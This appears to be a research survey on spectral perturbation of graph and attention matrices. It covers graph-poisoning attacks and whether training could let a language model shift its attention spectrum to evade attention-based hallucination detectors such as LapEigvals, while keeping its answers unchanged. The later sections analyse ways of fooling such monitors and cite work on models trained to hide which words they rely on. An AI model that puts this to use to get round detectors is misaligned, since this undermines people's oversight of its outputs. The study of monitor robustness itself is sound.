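Δλₖ ≈ δ(uᵢ − uⱼ)².

An edge affects an eigenvalue only if the eigenvector has different values at the edge's two ends. When a graph has two halves with few edges between them, the eigenvector of the Fiedler value is usually positive on one half and negative on the other. Adding an edge between the halves raises the Fiedler value noticeably, while adding one inside a half hardly changes it.

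Bamieh (2020), in *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)*, derives the rule in a more general form that also covers many non-symmetric matrices. Such a matrix has separate left and right eigenvectors, w and v. When they are scaled so that wᵀv = 1, the first-order change in the eigenvalue is wᵀ·ΔL·v.

### A path of three nodes

Take three nodes in a row, with an edge of weight 1 between the first and second and another between the second and third. The rows of the Laplacian are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1), and its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. Now join the two ends with an edge of weight w. The rule needs only the first and last entries of each eigenvector:

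| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Change when the ends are joined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1)/√2 | 2w |
| 3 | (1, −2, 1)/√6 | 0 |

The middle eigenvalue moves to 1 + 2w. The largest stays at 3 because its eigenvector has the same value at both ends. The rule is exact here because the new edge doesn't change any of the three eigenvectors.

Usually the eigenvectors change too, and then the rule is only approximate. If the edge between the first and second nodes is strengthened from 1 to 1.1, the rule predicts eigenvalues of 1.05 and 3.15, and the true values are 1.046 and 3.154. If the edge disappears, the rule predicts that the Fiedler value will fall from 1 to 0.5, but it falls to 0 because the first node no longer has any links.

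The rule can overestimate the Fiedler value but never underestimate it. The Fiedler value is the smallest value that xᵀLx can take when x has length 1 and its entries add up to 0. The old eigenvector is one such x, and using it with the new Laplacian gives exactly the rule's prediction. The new Fiedler value is therefore at most that prediction, and it is lower if some other x gives a smaller value.

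When w reaches 1, the path has become a triangle, with eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3. Above that point, 1 + 2w is larger than 3, so the two eigenvalues swap places in the sorted list. The Fiedler value, which had been rising at a rate of 2, stays at 3, and the largest eigenvalue begins to rise instead. If a detector reads sorted eigenvalues, its inputs would bend sharply at w = 1, although each eigenvalue follows a straight line when tracked separately.

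The triangle also has no unique set of eigenvectors. The vectors (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) belong to the eigenvalue 3, as does any combination of them, such as (1, −1, 0). Bamieh shows that the first-order rule still works when eigenvalues are equal if one chooses the combinations to suit the change. The ambiguity is a problem for spectral entropy, one of Noël's measures, which depends on how the hidden states divide among individual eigenvectors. When two eigenvalues are equal, the result can depend on which eigenvectors the software returns.

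### A limit on large changes

The first-order rule estimates the effect of a small change. Weyl's inequality gives a limit that holds for changes of any size. If L and E are symmetric matrices and the eigenvalues are in order of size, then for every k

|λₖ(L + E) − λₖ(L)| ≤ ‖E‖,

where ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. When a single edge changes by δ, this factor is 2|δ|, so no eigenvalue can move by more than twice the change in the edge. Joining the ends of the path reaches this limit, since the middle eigenvalue moves by 2w as long as w is at most 1.

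*TopoGuard* (2026) uses the inequality to show that a detector's spectrum is stable. The method defends systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It builds a graph by linking each item to the k items with the most similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). If noise moves each embedding by at most σ, the second-smallest eigenvalue moves by an amount of order kσ/d², where d is the smallest degree in the graph. This guarantee weakens quickly when some node has few or weak links. It also covers only noise of limited size, but training against a detector does not directly limit how far the eigenvalues move.

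Weyl's inequality can fail badly for matrices that are not symmetric. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has two eigenvalues of 0. If the lower-left entry changes from 0 to 0.0001, the eigenvalues become 0.01 and −0.01, so each moves 100 times as far as the entry did.

### Poisoning node embeddings

In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) used first-order estimates to choose which edges to change in an attack on DeepWalk. DeepWalk takes random walks through a graph and gives similar embeddings to nodes that often appear near each other on the walks. Other programs then use the embeddings to classify nodes or predict missing edges.

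The attacker may make f flips, each of which adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. The attacker picks the altered graph Â that maximises DeepWalk's loss ℒ(Â, Z*), where Z* is the best embedding for that graph, the one that minimises ℒ(Â, Z). Solving this directly would mean learning a new embedding for every possible set of flips.

Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid this by using an earlier result that DeepWalk in effect compresses a matrix built from the graph. With K numbers per node, an embedding can capture the K largest singular values of this matrix. The loss is the square root of the sum of the squares of the others. These singular values depend in turn on the solutions of Au = λDu, where A is here the table of edges, with 1 for linked and 0 for unlinked pairs, and D holds the degrees. For a flip between nodes i and j, they estimate

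Δλ ≈ Δw(2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)),

where Δw is 1 for an added edge and −1 for a removed one, and u is scaled so that uᵀDu = 1. The part with λ accounts for the change in the two nodes' degrees. From the new eigenvalues they compute an approximate loss for each candidate flip, and then they take the f flips with the highest loss. When adding edges, they consider a random sample of 20,000 candidates.

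Adding or removing an entire edge is not necessarily a small change. The rule was far off when the three-node path lost an edge, but it works much better in a graph with thousands of edges. For 5,000 random flips in Cora, the errors in the eigenvalues were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. The approximate loss had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss when K was 32. A simpler version, which followed the gradient of the loss with respect to the edges, had a correlation of only 0.11. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge, while a flip changes it by 1.

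Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the attack on two citation networks, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers and Citeseer with 2,110, and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. After each attack they retrained the embeddings and used them to classify the nodes. The table shows the loss in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, when they removed edges. For comparison, it includes an attack that removes the most central edges.

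| Dataset | Edges removed | Share of edges | F1 loss, spectral estimate | F1 loss, central edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 250 | 3.1% | 3.59% | 0.61% |
| Cora | 500 | 6.3% | 5.22% | 0.71% |
| Citeseer | 250 | 6.8% | 7.59% | 0.40% |
| Citeseer | 500 | 13.6% | 9.68% | 2.15% |

The losses were moderate, but several times as large as those from removing central edges. PolBlogs was less sensitive to removals and much more sensitive to additions. Adding 6 per cent more edges to it cut classification performance by over 23 per cent. The harmful edges in Cora didn't have unusual centrality or end-node degrees, so a defender could not have found them simply by checking either.

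Removing the edges also harmed models that the attack had not targeted. A GCN lost between 2.2 and 8.6 per cent of its F1 score across the four settings in the table. But with 250 edges removed from Cora, targeting central edges lowered the GCN's score by 6.3 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for the spectral method.

### Moving the whole spectrum

Lin and colleagues took a more direct approach. Their attack, SPAC, looks for the edits that move the spectrum furthest, without asking what the network will then predict. The objective is to maximise the distance

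√Σₖ(λₖ − λ′ₖ)²,

where λₖ and λ′ₖ are the k-th eigenvalues before and after the edits. Their main experiments allowed edits to 5 per cent of the edges, which is about 264 edits in Cora.

SPAC uses the normalised Laplacian, which divides each edge weight by the square root of the product of its end nodes' degrees. The eigenvalues then lie between 0 and 2. This changes how they respond to an edit. Bojchevski and Günnemann give the first-order rule for this case as

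Δλ ≈ δ[(uᵢ − uⱼ)² − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)],

with u scaled as before. For the three-node path, the normalised eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2. Joining the ends with a small weight w raises the middle one by about w and lowers the largest by about w, whereas the ordinary Laplacian's largest eigenvalue stays at 3. Adding an edge can therefore lower a normalised eigenvalue, which never happens with the ordinary Laplacian. (For the ordinary Laplacian, Bojchevski and Günnemann's appendix prints the rule with a minus sign, but their own proof gives the plus sign used here.)

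To search for edits, Lin and colleagues let each edit take any value between 0 and 1. They use the eigenvectors to find the direction that most increases the distance, and take 100 steps, updating the direction each time. They then treat the final values as probabilities and draw the actual edits at random. Equal eigenvalues would make the direction ill-defined, so they add a little noise to the graph to separate them. Computing the full spectrum at every step is slow, so a faster version uses only the 128 smallest and 64 largest eigenvalues, computing them exactly every ten steps and using first-order estimates in between. On Cora, this reduced the running time from 213 to 75 seconds.

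The attacked model was a two-layer GCN trained on 20 labelled nodes per class. The table gives its error rate on 1,000 test nodes, and the SPAC results use the slower, exact version of SPAC. The random edits column covers edits made after training.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | No edits | Random edits | SPAC after training | SPAC before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 18.4% | 18.9% | 22.0% | 22.2% |
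| Citeseer | 3,312 | 4,536 | 29.5% | 30.1% | 31.4% | 33.8% |
| Polblogs | 1,490 | 16,715 | 12.8% | 15.3% | 21.2% | 23.4% |
| Blogcatalog | 5,196 | 171,743 | 27.6% | 28.0% | 35.4% | 47.8% |

SPAC did more damage than random edits on every dataset, but the size of the effect varied widely. Editing after training raised the error rate by only 1.9 percentage points on Citeseer, while poisoning raised it by 20.2 points on Blogcatalog, a social network.

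A large change in the spectrum does not necessarily cause many wrong predictions. On Cora, an attack that directly maximised the network's classification loss reached an error rate of 23.7 per cent, compared with 22.0 for SPAC, and combining the two objectives reached 25.5. On Polblogs, SPAC alone did better than either the direct attack or the combination. Lin and colleagues note that SPAC controls only the eigenvalues, although a GCN's output also depends on the eigenvectors. This matters for a detector that uses only eigenvalues, because a network can produce different outputs from two graphs with similar spectra.

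### Attacks since 2024

Graph transformers, a newer kind of graph model, let every node attend to every other node, and they receive information about the edges separately. In some designs, this information is the Laplacian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first attacks tailored to graph transformers and tested them on five designs.

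For the designs with spectral inputs, they reused the first-order rule for eigenvalues and added the matching rule for eigenvectors:

Δuₖ ≈ Σₘ [uₘᵀ·ΔL·uₖ / (λₖ − λₘ)]uₘ,

where the sum covers the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues differ from λₖ. The denominator shows why eigenvectors are harder to handle than eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues differ by 0.001, even a small edit can turn their eigenvectors a long way, although Weyl's inequality still keeps the eigenvalues themselves close to where they were.

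Some of the transformers were very fragile. In one test, they had to recognise fake news from the pattern of users who shared a story, and the attacker could add users from other stories as if they had shared this one too. Changing 2 per cent of the edges was enough to halve a model's accuracy. The exception was the Spectral Attention Network (SAN), which uses the smallest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors and was surprisingly robust on both fake-news datasets.

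SAN's result is weak evidence that spectral inputs resist attack, because its apparent robustness may come from the attacker's poor approximations. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, the attack built for SAN did less damage to it than edits copied from an attack on a GCN. Foth and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalue and eigenvector approximations may have added noise to the search or made the problem harder to optimise.

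Akhondzadeh and colleagues give a broader reason to doubt attacks that follow gradients. A gradient estimates the effect of flipping each edge separately, but two flips together can have the opposite effect to each flip alone. Their gradient-free method, EvA, keeps a population of candidate edits, combines the most damaging ones, makes random changes and repeats. EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 per cent more, on average, than the best earlier attack. It needs only the value of its objective for each candidate, so it also works on objectives with no usable gradient.

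Other recent attacks replace the search with a formula. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) adds new nodes to a graph instead of altering its existing edges. It queries the network once, collects the output for every node in a matrix Z, and weights the new edges in proportion to the entries of the main eigenvector of ZZᵀ. For a simplified two-layer network, Kohli and Sikdar prove that a version of this choice, based on the network's parameters, changes the output as much as possible for a given total edge weight. The attack also reduced the performance of more complex networks. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses similar mathematics to change node features while keeping the edges fixed. Both attacks use eigenvectors to find a direction of change to which the network is sensitive, and neither is designed to give the Laplacian a particular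 spectrum.

Researchers also use these methods to make models more robust. *LapDDPM* (2025), which generates single-cell data, changes continuous edge weights during training in proportion to the product of two entries of an eigenvector. This is meant to train the model to handle a distorted spectrum. Foth and colleagues made one fragile transformer much more robust by training it on attacked graphs. *Spectrally unstable nodes drive reliability failures in graph learning* (2024) reports that isolating the most unstable nodes raised average accuracy under attack from 56.8 to 67.4 per cent.

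### From citation graphs to attention graphs

The first-order rule suits attention graphs better than citation graphs. A citation is either present or absent, but attention weights vary continuously, and training usually changes a model's parameters in small steps. The problems that Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe for adding or removing whole edges are therefore less serious for attention graphs.

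Attention graphs also have a constraint that citation graphs lack. Each row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so a token can attend more to one token only by attending less to another or to itself. Suppose token i moves an amount ε of its attention from token j to token k. Averaging the matrix with its transpose, as Noël does, halves each change. The link between i and j loses ε/2, the link between i and k gains ε/2, and each eigenvalue changes by about

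(ε/2)[(uᵢ − uₖ)² − (uᵢ − uⱼ)²].

By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue can move by more than about 0.87ε. The sum of the eigenvalues stays the same, because it always equals the number of tokens minus their total attention to themselves. If token i instead moves the attention from token j to itself, one link weakens and none strengthens, so no eigenvalue can rise.

To see the size of these effects, suppose we move 0.1 of the fourth token's attention from the first token to the third in the previous section's four-token example.

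| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth token's attention | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Eigenvalues, symmetrised | 0, 0.521, 0.850, 1.229 | 0, 0.574, 0.822, 1.204 |
| Eigenvalues, LapEigvals | −0.325, 0.133, 0, 0 | −0.350, 0.133, 0.050, 0 |

For the symmetrised graph, the first-order rule gives a Fiedler value of 0.585, slightly above the true 0.574. Noël's detectors would measure a much smaller change, because they average all the heads in a layer. With 32 heads, moving 0.1 of one token's attention in one head can shift an eigenvalue of the layer's graph by at most 0.003.

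Many small shifts in attention can add up when they involve the same token, as they would with an attention sink. Suppose that in a text of 200 tokens, every token after the first gives half its attention to the first token and half to itself. The symmetrised graph has a Fiedler value of 0.25 and a largest eigenvalue of 50. If each of the 199 later tokens moves 0.01 of its attention from itself to the first token, the Fiedler value rises to 0.255 and the largest eigenvalue rises to 51. So a detector's sensitivity to a change in the sink depends heavily on which eigenvalues it uses.

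LapEigvals in its original form doesn't need any of these approximations. Each eigenvalue that Binkowski and colleagues use is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself, so changes in it can be calculated directly from the attention weights. If ε of one token's attention moves from token j to token k, both different from the first token, eigenvalue j falls by ε divided by the number of tokens that can attend to j, and eigenvalue k rises by ε divided by the number that can attend to k. In the table, the first eigenvalue falls by 0.1/4 and the third rises by 0.1/2.

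A detector called LapEigvals may, however, use a symmetrised attention matrix. *CHORD* (2026) adapts the method so that a probe trained on one language model can work on another. The adapted version makes the attention matrix symmetric, builds a normalised Laplacian and computes its smallest eigenvalues above the trivial one. The probe's inputs are the mean and standard deviation of these eigenvalues across the heads of each layer. The first-order rule for the normalised Laplacian is needed to predict how these inputs respond to a change in attention. This version also keeps only selected tokens, so the rows of its smaller matrix need not sum to 1, and attention can move into or out of the graph.

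In the original LapEigvals, the probe's inputs depart from a straight line only because the method sorts the eigenvalues and keeps the largest. Suppose the probe keeps two eigenvalues per head and the fourth token in the example continues to move attention from the first token to the third. The probe's second input rises from 0 at half the rate of the shift, while the first stays at 0.133. Once the token has moved about 0.27 of its attention, the third token's eigenvalue passes 0.133 and becomes the first input, which then rises while the second stays at 0.133. Each input is therefore piecewise linear in the attention weights, meaning that its graph is made of straight segments joined at bends. The probe's total, before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1, is a weighted sum of these inputs, so it is piecewise linear too. Between the bends, its gradient gives the exact effect of moving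 attention from one token to another.

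## Can a transformer change its attention spectrum without changing its answers?

In principle, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) can change its attention spectrum and still give the same answers. In a long text, many different attention matrices produce exactly the same output from a head. Training might not find them, because a model uses the same parameters to compute its attention weights for every text. In experiments on text classifiers, training changed attention substantially with little loss of accuracy, although the largest changes did lower it. Those experiments did not measure eigenvalues.

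### Why a model has less freedom than a graph attacker

A graph attacker edits edges directly, but a language model can't set its attention weights directly. It computes them with learned matrices, using the same matrices for every token of every text. If training alters these matrices so that one token in a false biography receives less attention, attention also shifts in true biographies, recipes and computer programs. Training could therefore probably shift the eigenvalues of all texts together more easily than those of false answers alone.

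A change in one layer can also affect later layers through the hidden states. In a model with 32 layers, a change in layer 5 can alter attention in the 27 layers after it. LapEigvals uses attention from every layer, so a change that lowers its score through one head could raise it through others. This doesn't happen if the head's output stays the same, because the later layers then receive the same hidden states.

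### The condition for an unchanged output

A matrix W, the output projection, converts a head's output at token u, which is the sum of Aᵤᵢ·Vᵢ, to the length of a hidden state. If each attention weight changes by ΔAᵤᵢ and the value vectors stay fixed, the result at token u is the same exactly when

Σᵢ ΔAᵤᵢ·Vᵢ·W = 0.

The changes in a row must also add up to 0, and no weight can become negative.

The table compares two ways of moving 0.2 of the last token's attention away from the second token in the four-token example from the earlier sections.

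| | Original | All 0.2 to the first token | 0.1 each to the first and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's attention | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Eigenvalues, LapEigvals | −0.325, 0.133, 0, 0 | −0.275, 0.067, 0, 0 | −0.300, 0.067, 0.050, 0 |
| Fiedler value, symmetrised | 0.521 | 0.507 | 0.563 |
| Change in output | none | 0.2(V₁ − V₂) | 0.1V₁ − 0.2V₂ + 0.1V₃ |

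The first shift preserves the output only if the first two tokens have the same value vector, or if W removes the difference between them. The second preserves it whenever V₂ lies halfway between V₁ and V₃. If the value vectors were the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the first shift would lower the output by 0.2 and the second would leave it unchanged, although both shifts change the eigenvalues.

A model can also keep its answers without meeting this condition. Other heads in the layer may cancel the change, later layers may not use it, or the model may produce the same words with slightly different probabilities. Training can also change a layer's value vectors without affecting that layer's own attention spectrum. Dahlem and colleagues point out that the matrix an attention-based detector analyses depends on the queries, the keys and the rule that blocks later tokens, but not on the values.

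### Long texts leave room for other attention weights

In the example, the output stayed the same because V₂ happened to lie halfway between two other value vectors. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that value vectors always have relations of this kind when a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries. In their terms, the attention weights are then not identifiable, meaning that the head's output does not determine them uniquely.

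The proof works by counting equations. Suppose a token can attend to n tokens and each value vector has d entries. Keeping the output fixed imposes at most d equations on the n changes in attention, and keeping the row sum at 1 imposes one more, so at least n − d − 1 independent directions of change remain. Softmax makes every weight greater than 0, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive.

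Brunner and colleagues worked mainly with BERT, an older model in which every token can attend to every other and value vectors have 64 entries. They say the analysis extends easily to models such as GPT, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In those models, the number of free directions depends on the token's position. With value vectors of 128 entries, the 1,000th token has at least 871 free directions, while the 100th generally has none. A short question with a short answer may therefore allow no exact shifts.

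The theorem guarantees that other weights exist, but they may be close to the original ones. A weight of 0.0001 can fall by only 0.0001 before it reaches zero. When a sink takes 95 per cent of a token's attention and 999 other tokens share the rest, most weights are about this small, so even a tiny step in a free direction can bring one of them to zero. A head dominated by one sink might therefore have hundreds of free directions, but its eigenvalues still couldn't change much without changing its output.

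Brunner and colleagues also split the attention weights into a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention, and a part that the value vectors cancel. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, the correlation between effective and ordinary attention fell as the texts grew longer. BERT's middle layers appeared to attend heavily to a token that marks the end of a passage, but this peak was absent from the effective attention. An ordinary attention matrix can therefore contain prominent features that don't affect the output but do affect the eigenvalues a detector computes from the whole matrix. Effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to treat as links in a graph. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a related version in which each row is still a probability distribution.

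The proof doesn't show that a model could produce the alternative attention weights, because it starts from the weights and not from the queries and keys that generate them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) examines whether suitable queries and keys exist. The match scores come from multiplying the queries by the keys, so the rank of the score matrix (its number of independent rows) can't exceed the length of a key vector. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a head has about 500,000 attention weights, but with vectors of 128 entries its queries and keys contain only 256,000 numbers.

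A transformer therefore cannot produce many of the alternatives that Brunner and colleagues allow. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention is more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, though still not unique in general. They also suggest making key vectors shorter, which restricts the alternatives further, and report that their more identifiable designs performed as well as standard ones on ten text-classification datasets. Both papers consider one text at a time, so neither shows that a single set of parameters could shift attention suitably across thousands of texts.

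### Sinks that contribute little to the output

An approximate shift needs no exact cancellation if the tokens that gain and lose attention contribute little anyway. Many sinks fit this description. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives a short derivation of the reason, which rests on the inequality

‖Σᵢ Aᵤᵢ·Vᵢ‖ ≤ Σᵢ Aᵤᵢ·‖Vᵢ‖,

where ‖Vᵢ‖ is the length of a value vector. Attention to a token with a short value vector can add only a little to the output.

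Such sinks probably arise because a head's attention weights must always sum to 1, even at a token where the head has nothing useful to add. The head can keep its output close to zero by putting most of its attention on a sink whose value vector is near zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that if a head puts all its attention on one token and must output exactly zero, that token's value vector must be zero.

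Measurements on real models are consistent with this. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, the first token's value vector had a median length of 5 to 30 per cent of that of a typical value vector in the same head. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the value vectors of delimiters such as punctuation were longer than the first token's but shorter than those of meaningful words. The review *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists similar findings for BERT and for models that process images.

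Two experiments tested whether the short vectors matter. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave that token more than 75 per cent of their attention. Performance stayed about the same or improved slightly. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off one head at a time and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Switching off heads with high sink scores for the first token consistently had little effect.

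Moving attention between the sink and another token has little effect on the output only if both tokens have short value vectors. In the four-token example, moving 0.2 of attention from the second token to the first changes the output by 0.2(V₁ − V₂). If V₁ is zero, the change is −0.2V₂, so the output loses half of the second token's contribution. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1, a comma's has length 0.3 and a typical word's has length 1. Moving 0.1 of attention between the first token and the comma changes the output by at most 0.04, while moving it between two typical words can change it by up to 0.2.

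Texts often contain more than one attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks that appear in the middle layers, where the first token's sink score is lowest, and last for between 2 and 22 layers. If attention moved from the first token to a comma, the comma's eigenvalue in LapEigvals would rise and could become one of the largest values, which the probe uses. Training could therefore alter the probe's score in at least one way that has little effect on the model's answers.

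Large shifts of attention away from sinks, however, can change a model's answers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues removed the first few tokens from a model's working memory. The model's predictions collapsed, and keeping just four of those tokens restored them. The sink's value vector may be nearly empty, but removing the sink sends its share of attention to tokens with larger value vectors. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that ordinary attention needs sinks for some tasks where the correct behaviour depends on a trigger.

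### Experiments on attention as an explanation

The best evidence on how far training can move attention comes from a 2019 debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. For example, a model might classify a film review as negative while giving most of its attention to the word "waste". The debate was over whether that attention shows that "waste" was the reason for the classification.

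Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea by looking for very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Most of their models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. For one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction for this review by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in most of their datasets. One exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, because when a patient had the disease, a few words indicated it, and moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

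Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed, whereas a real model computes attention with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. They measured the difference in attention on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to 0.693, for weights with no overlap. The table shows F1 scores, with the average difference from the original attention in brackets.

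| Dataset | Original attention | Equal attention to every word | Changed attention | Most strongly changed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 (0.409) | 0.643 (0.693) |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 (0.481) | 0.872 (0.693) |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 (0.405) | 0.885 (0.691) |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 (0.514) | 0.811 (0.653) |

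Training could thus move attention more than halfway along the scale with almost no loss in performance. Moving it further lowered F1 on the hospital records below the score for equal attention. On the film reviews, performance fell only slightly, but attention did little for those tasks anyway, since equal weights worked nearly as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, but that the text-by-text results had made manipulation look considerably easier than it is.

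They also found that a model with changed attention could still classify reviews well even though its attention no longer pointed to the words that mattered. They tested this by giving the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the long film reviews, the original weights produced an F1 of 0.905, equal weights produced 0.863, and weights from a model with changed attention produced 0.700.

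In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues studied models that had learned to give almost no attention to certain words while still using them. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, and the low-attention words were those that revealed the person's gender. Another was to judge a film review with an unrelated sentence attached, and the low-attention words were the whole review. The table shows the models trained most strongly against attending to these words.

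| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with attention suppressed | Attention to the words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 99.7%, under 0.001% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 96.2%, under 0.001% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 49.1% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 77.7%, 0.07% |
| Film reviews, word vectors only | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 48.4%, 8.7% |

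The BERT figures give the attention in whichever head attended most to the words. BERT lost almost none of its ability to judge the reviews, while the two smaller models lost much or all of theirs. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had too few parameters to both suppress attention and stay accurate. If they are right, such changes would be easier still for large language models. The loss of performance was clearer in translation from English to German. Cutting attention to the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent lowered the quality score from 24.4 to 23.7, and cutting it to 1.1 per cent lowered the score to 20.6.

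The models kept their accuracy in different ways. When Pruthi and colleagues set a recurrent network's attention to gendered pronouns to zero, it still identified the gender in over 99 per cent of biographies, because it had already passed the information to neighbouring words. The simplest model could not pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, so that even a tiny amount of attention to them had an effect. A transformer could use either method, because its layers mix information between tokens and its value vectors can grow.

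Later results were less uniform. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention for these tasks. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), changing attention disturbed the predictions more when the original model had also learned to fill in masked words, with one exception. Language models mainly learn to predict words, so their attention may be harder to change than a film-review classifier's.

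These experiments also targeted fewer attention weights than an attention-spectrum detector uses. The classifiers had one list of attention weights per text, and in BERT the training targeted the attention of one special token. LapEigvals averages over the attention of every token, so in a text of 200 tokens, redirecting all of the last token's attention changes the first token's sink score by at most 0.005. The studies show that training can route information around chosen attention weights, but none attempted the coordinated changes at many tokens needed to move the spectrum by a large amount.

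### Models that work without strong sinks

Some recent language models perform well with an attention pattern very different from the usual one. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each head. The gate multiplies each entry of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's hidden state. A head can then contribute almost nothing by closing its gate, instead of by sending its attention to a sink.

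They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model from scratch on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GSM8K is a test of grade-school arithmetic.

| Version | Attention to the first token | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| Separate gates for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |
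| Gates shared between heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 | 53.15 |
| Gates that never close below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 | 52.75 |

The three gated versions score within one point of each other on MMLU, although their attention to the first token ranges from about 5 to 45 per cent. A model therefore does not need strong attention sinks to perform well, and models of similar ability can have very different spectra.

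The gates also weaken the connection between attention and output. A detector that reads attention matrices uses the weights from before the gate acts. In the version with separate gates, the average gate value was 0.116, so a typical entry of a head's output shrank to about 12 per cent of its size. Where a gate is nearly closed, attention can change a great deal with almost no effect on the answer. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) examined the spectrum of the heads' outputs, not of the attention matrix, after rescaling to remove overall differences in size. The patterns across tokens most closely aligned with sinks kept 74 per cent of their strength after gating, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5 per cent.

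The design is no longer limited to research models. Kim and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next uses it, and Rizwan and colleagues describe a version in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, a running summary of the text replaces ordinary attention, so those layers don't compute the kind of attention matrix that LapEigvals uses. Rizwan and colleagues also tested models of about one million parameters and found that gates did not remove the sinks, but changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. This suggests that what a model is trained to do can change its attention as much as its architecture does, though models this small are weak evidence about large ones.

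All these models learned their attention patterns from the start of training. A developer who trains against a detector usually begins with a finished model, whose other parameters already depend on its attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) added gates to Qwen3 models during fine-tuning and got consistently worse results than with its own method, which weakens sinks without acting on the attention module directly. The paper suggests that late gating disrupts representations the model has already learned. The models trained with gates from the start show that a transformer can answer well with a very different spectrum, but changing a finished model's spectrum that much may be hard to do without hurting its performance.

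### Sinks that do affect the output

SinkProbe gives more weight to sinks with long value vectors, which Binkowski and colleagues call computationally active because their content reaches every token that attends to them. The argument that a model can change its attention spectrum with little effect on its output assumes the opposite, that the detector depends on sinks with short value vectors. Suppose an active sink's value vector is three times as long as a typical one. Moving 0.1 of attention from this sink to a typical token changes the output by 0.2 to 0.4 times the length of a typical value vector. That is at least five times the maximum change of 0.04 for the earlier shift between the first token and a comma.

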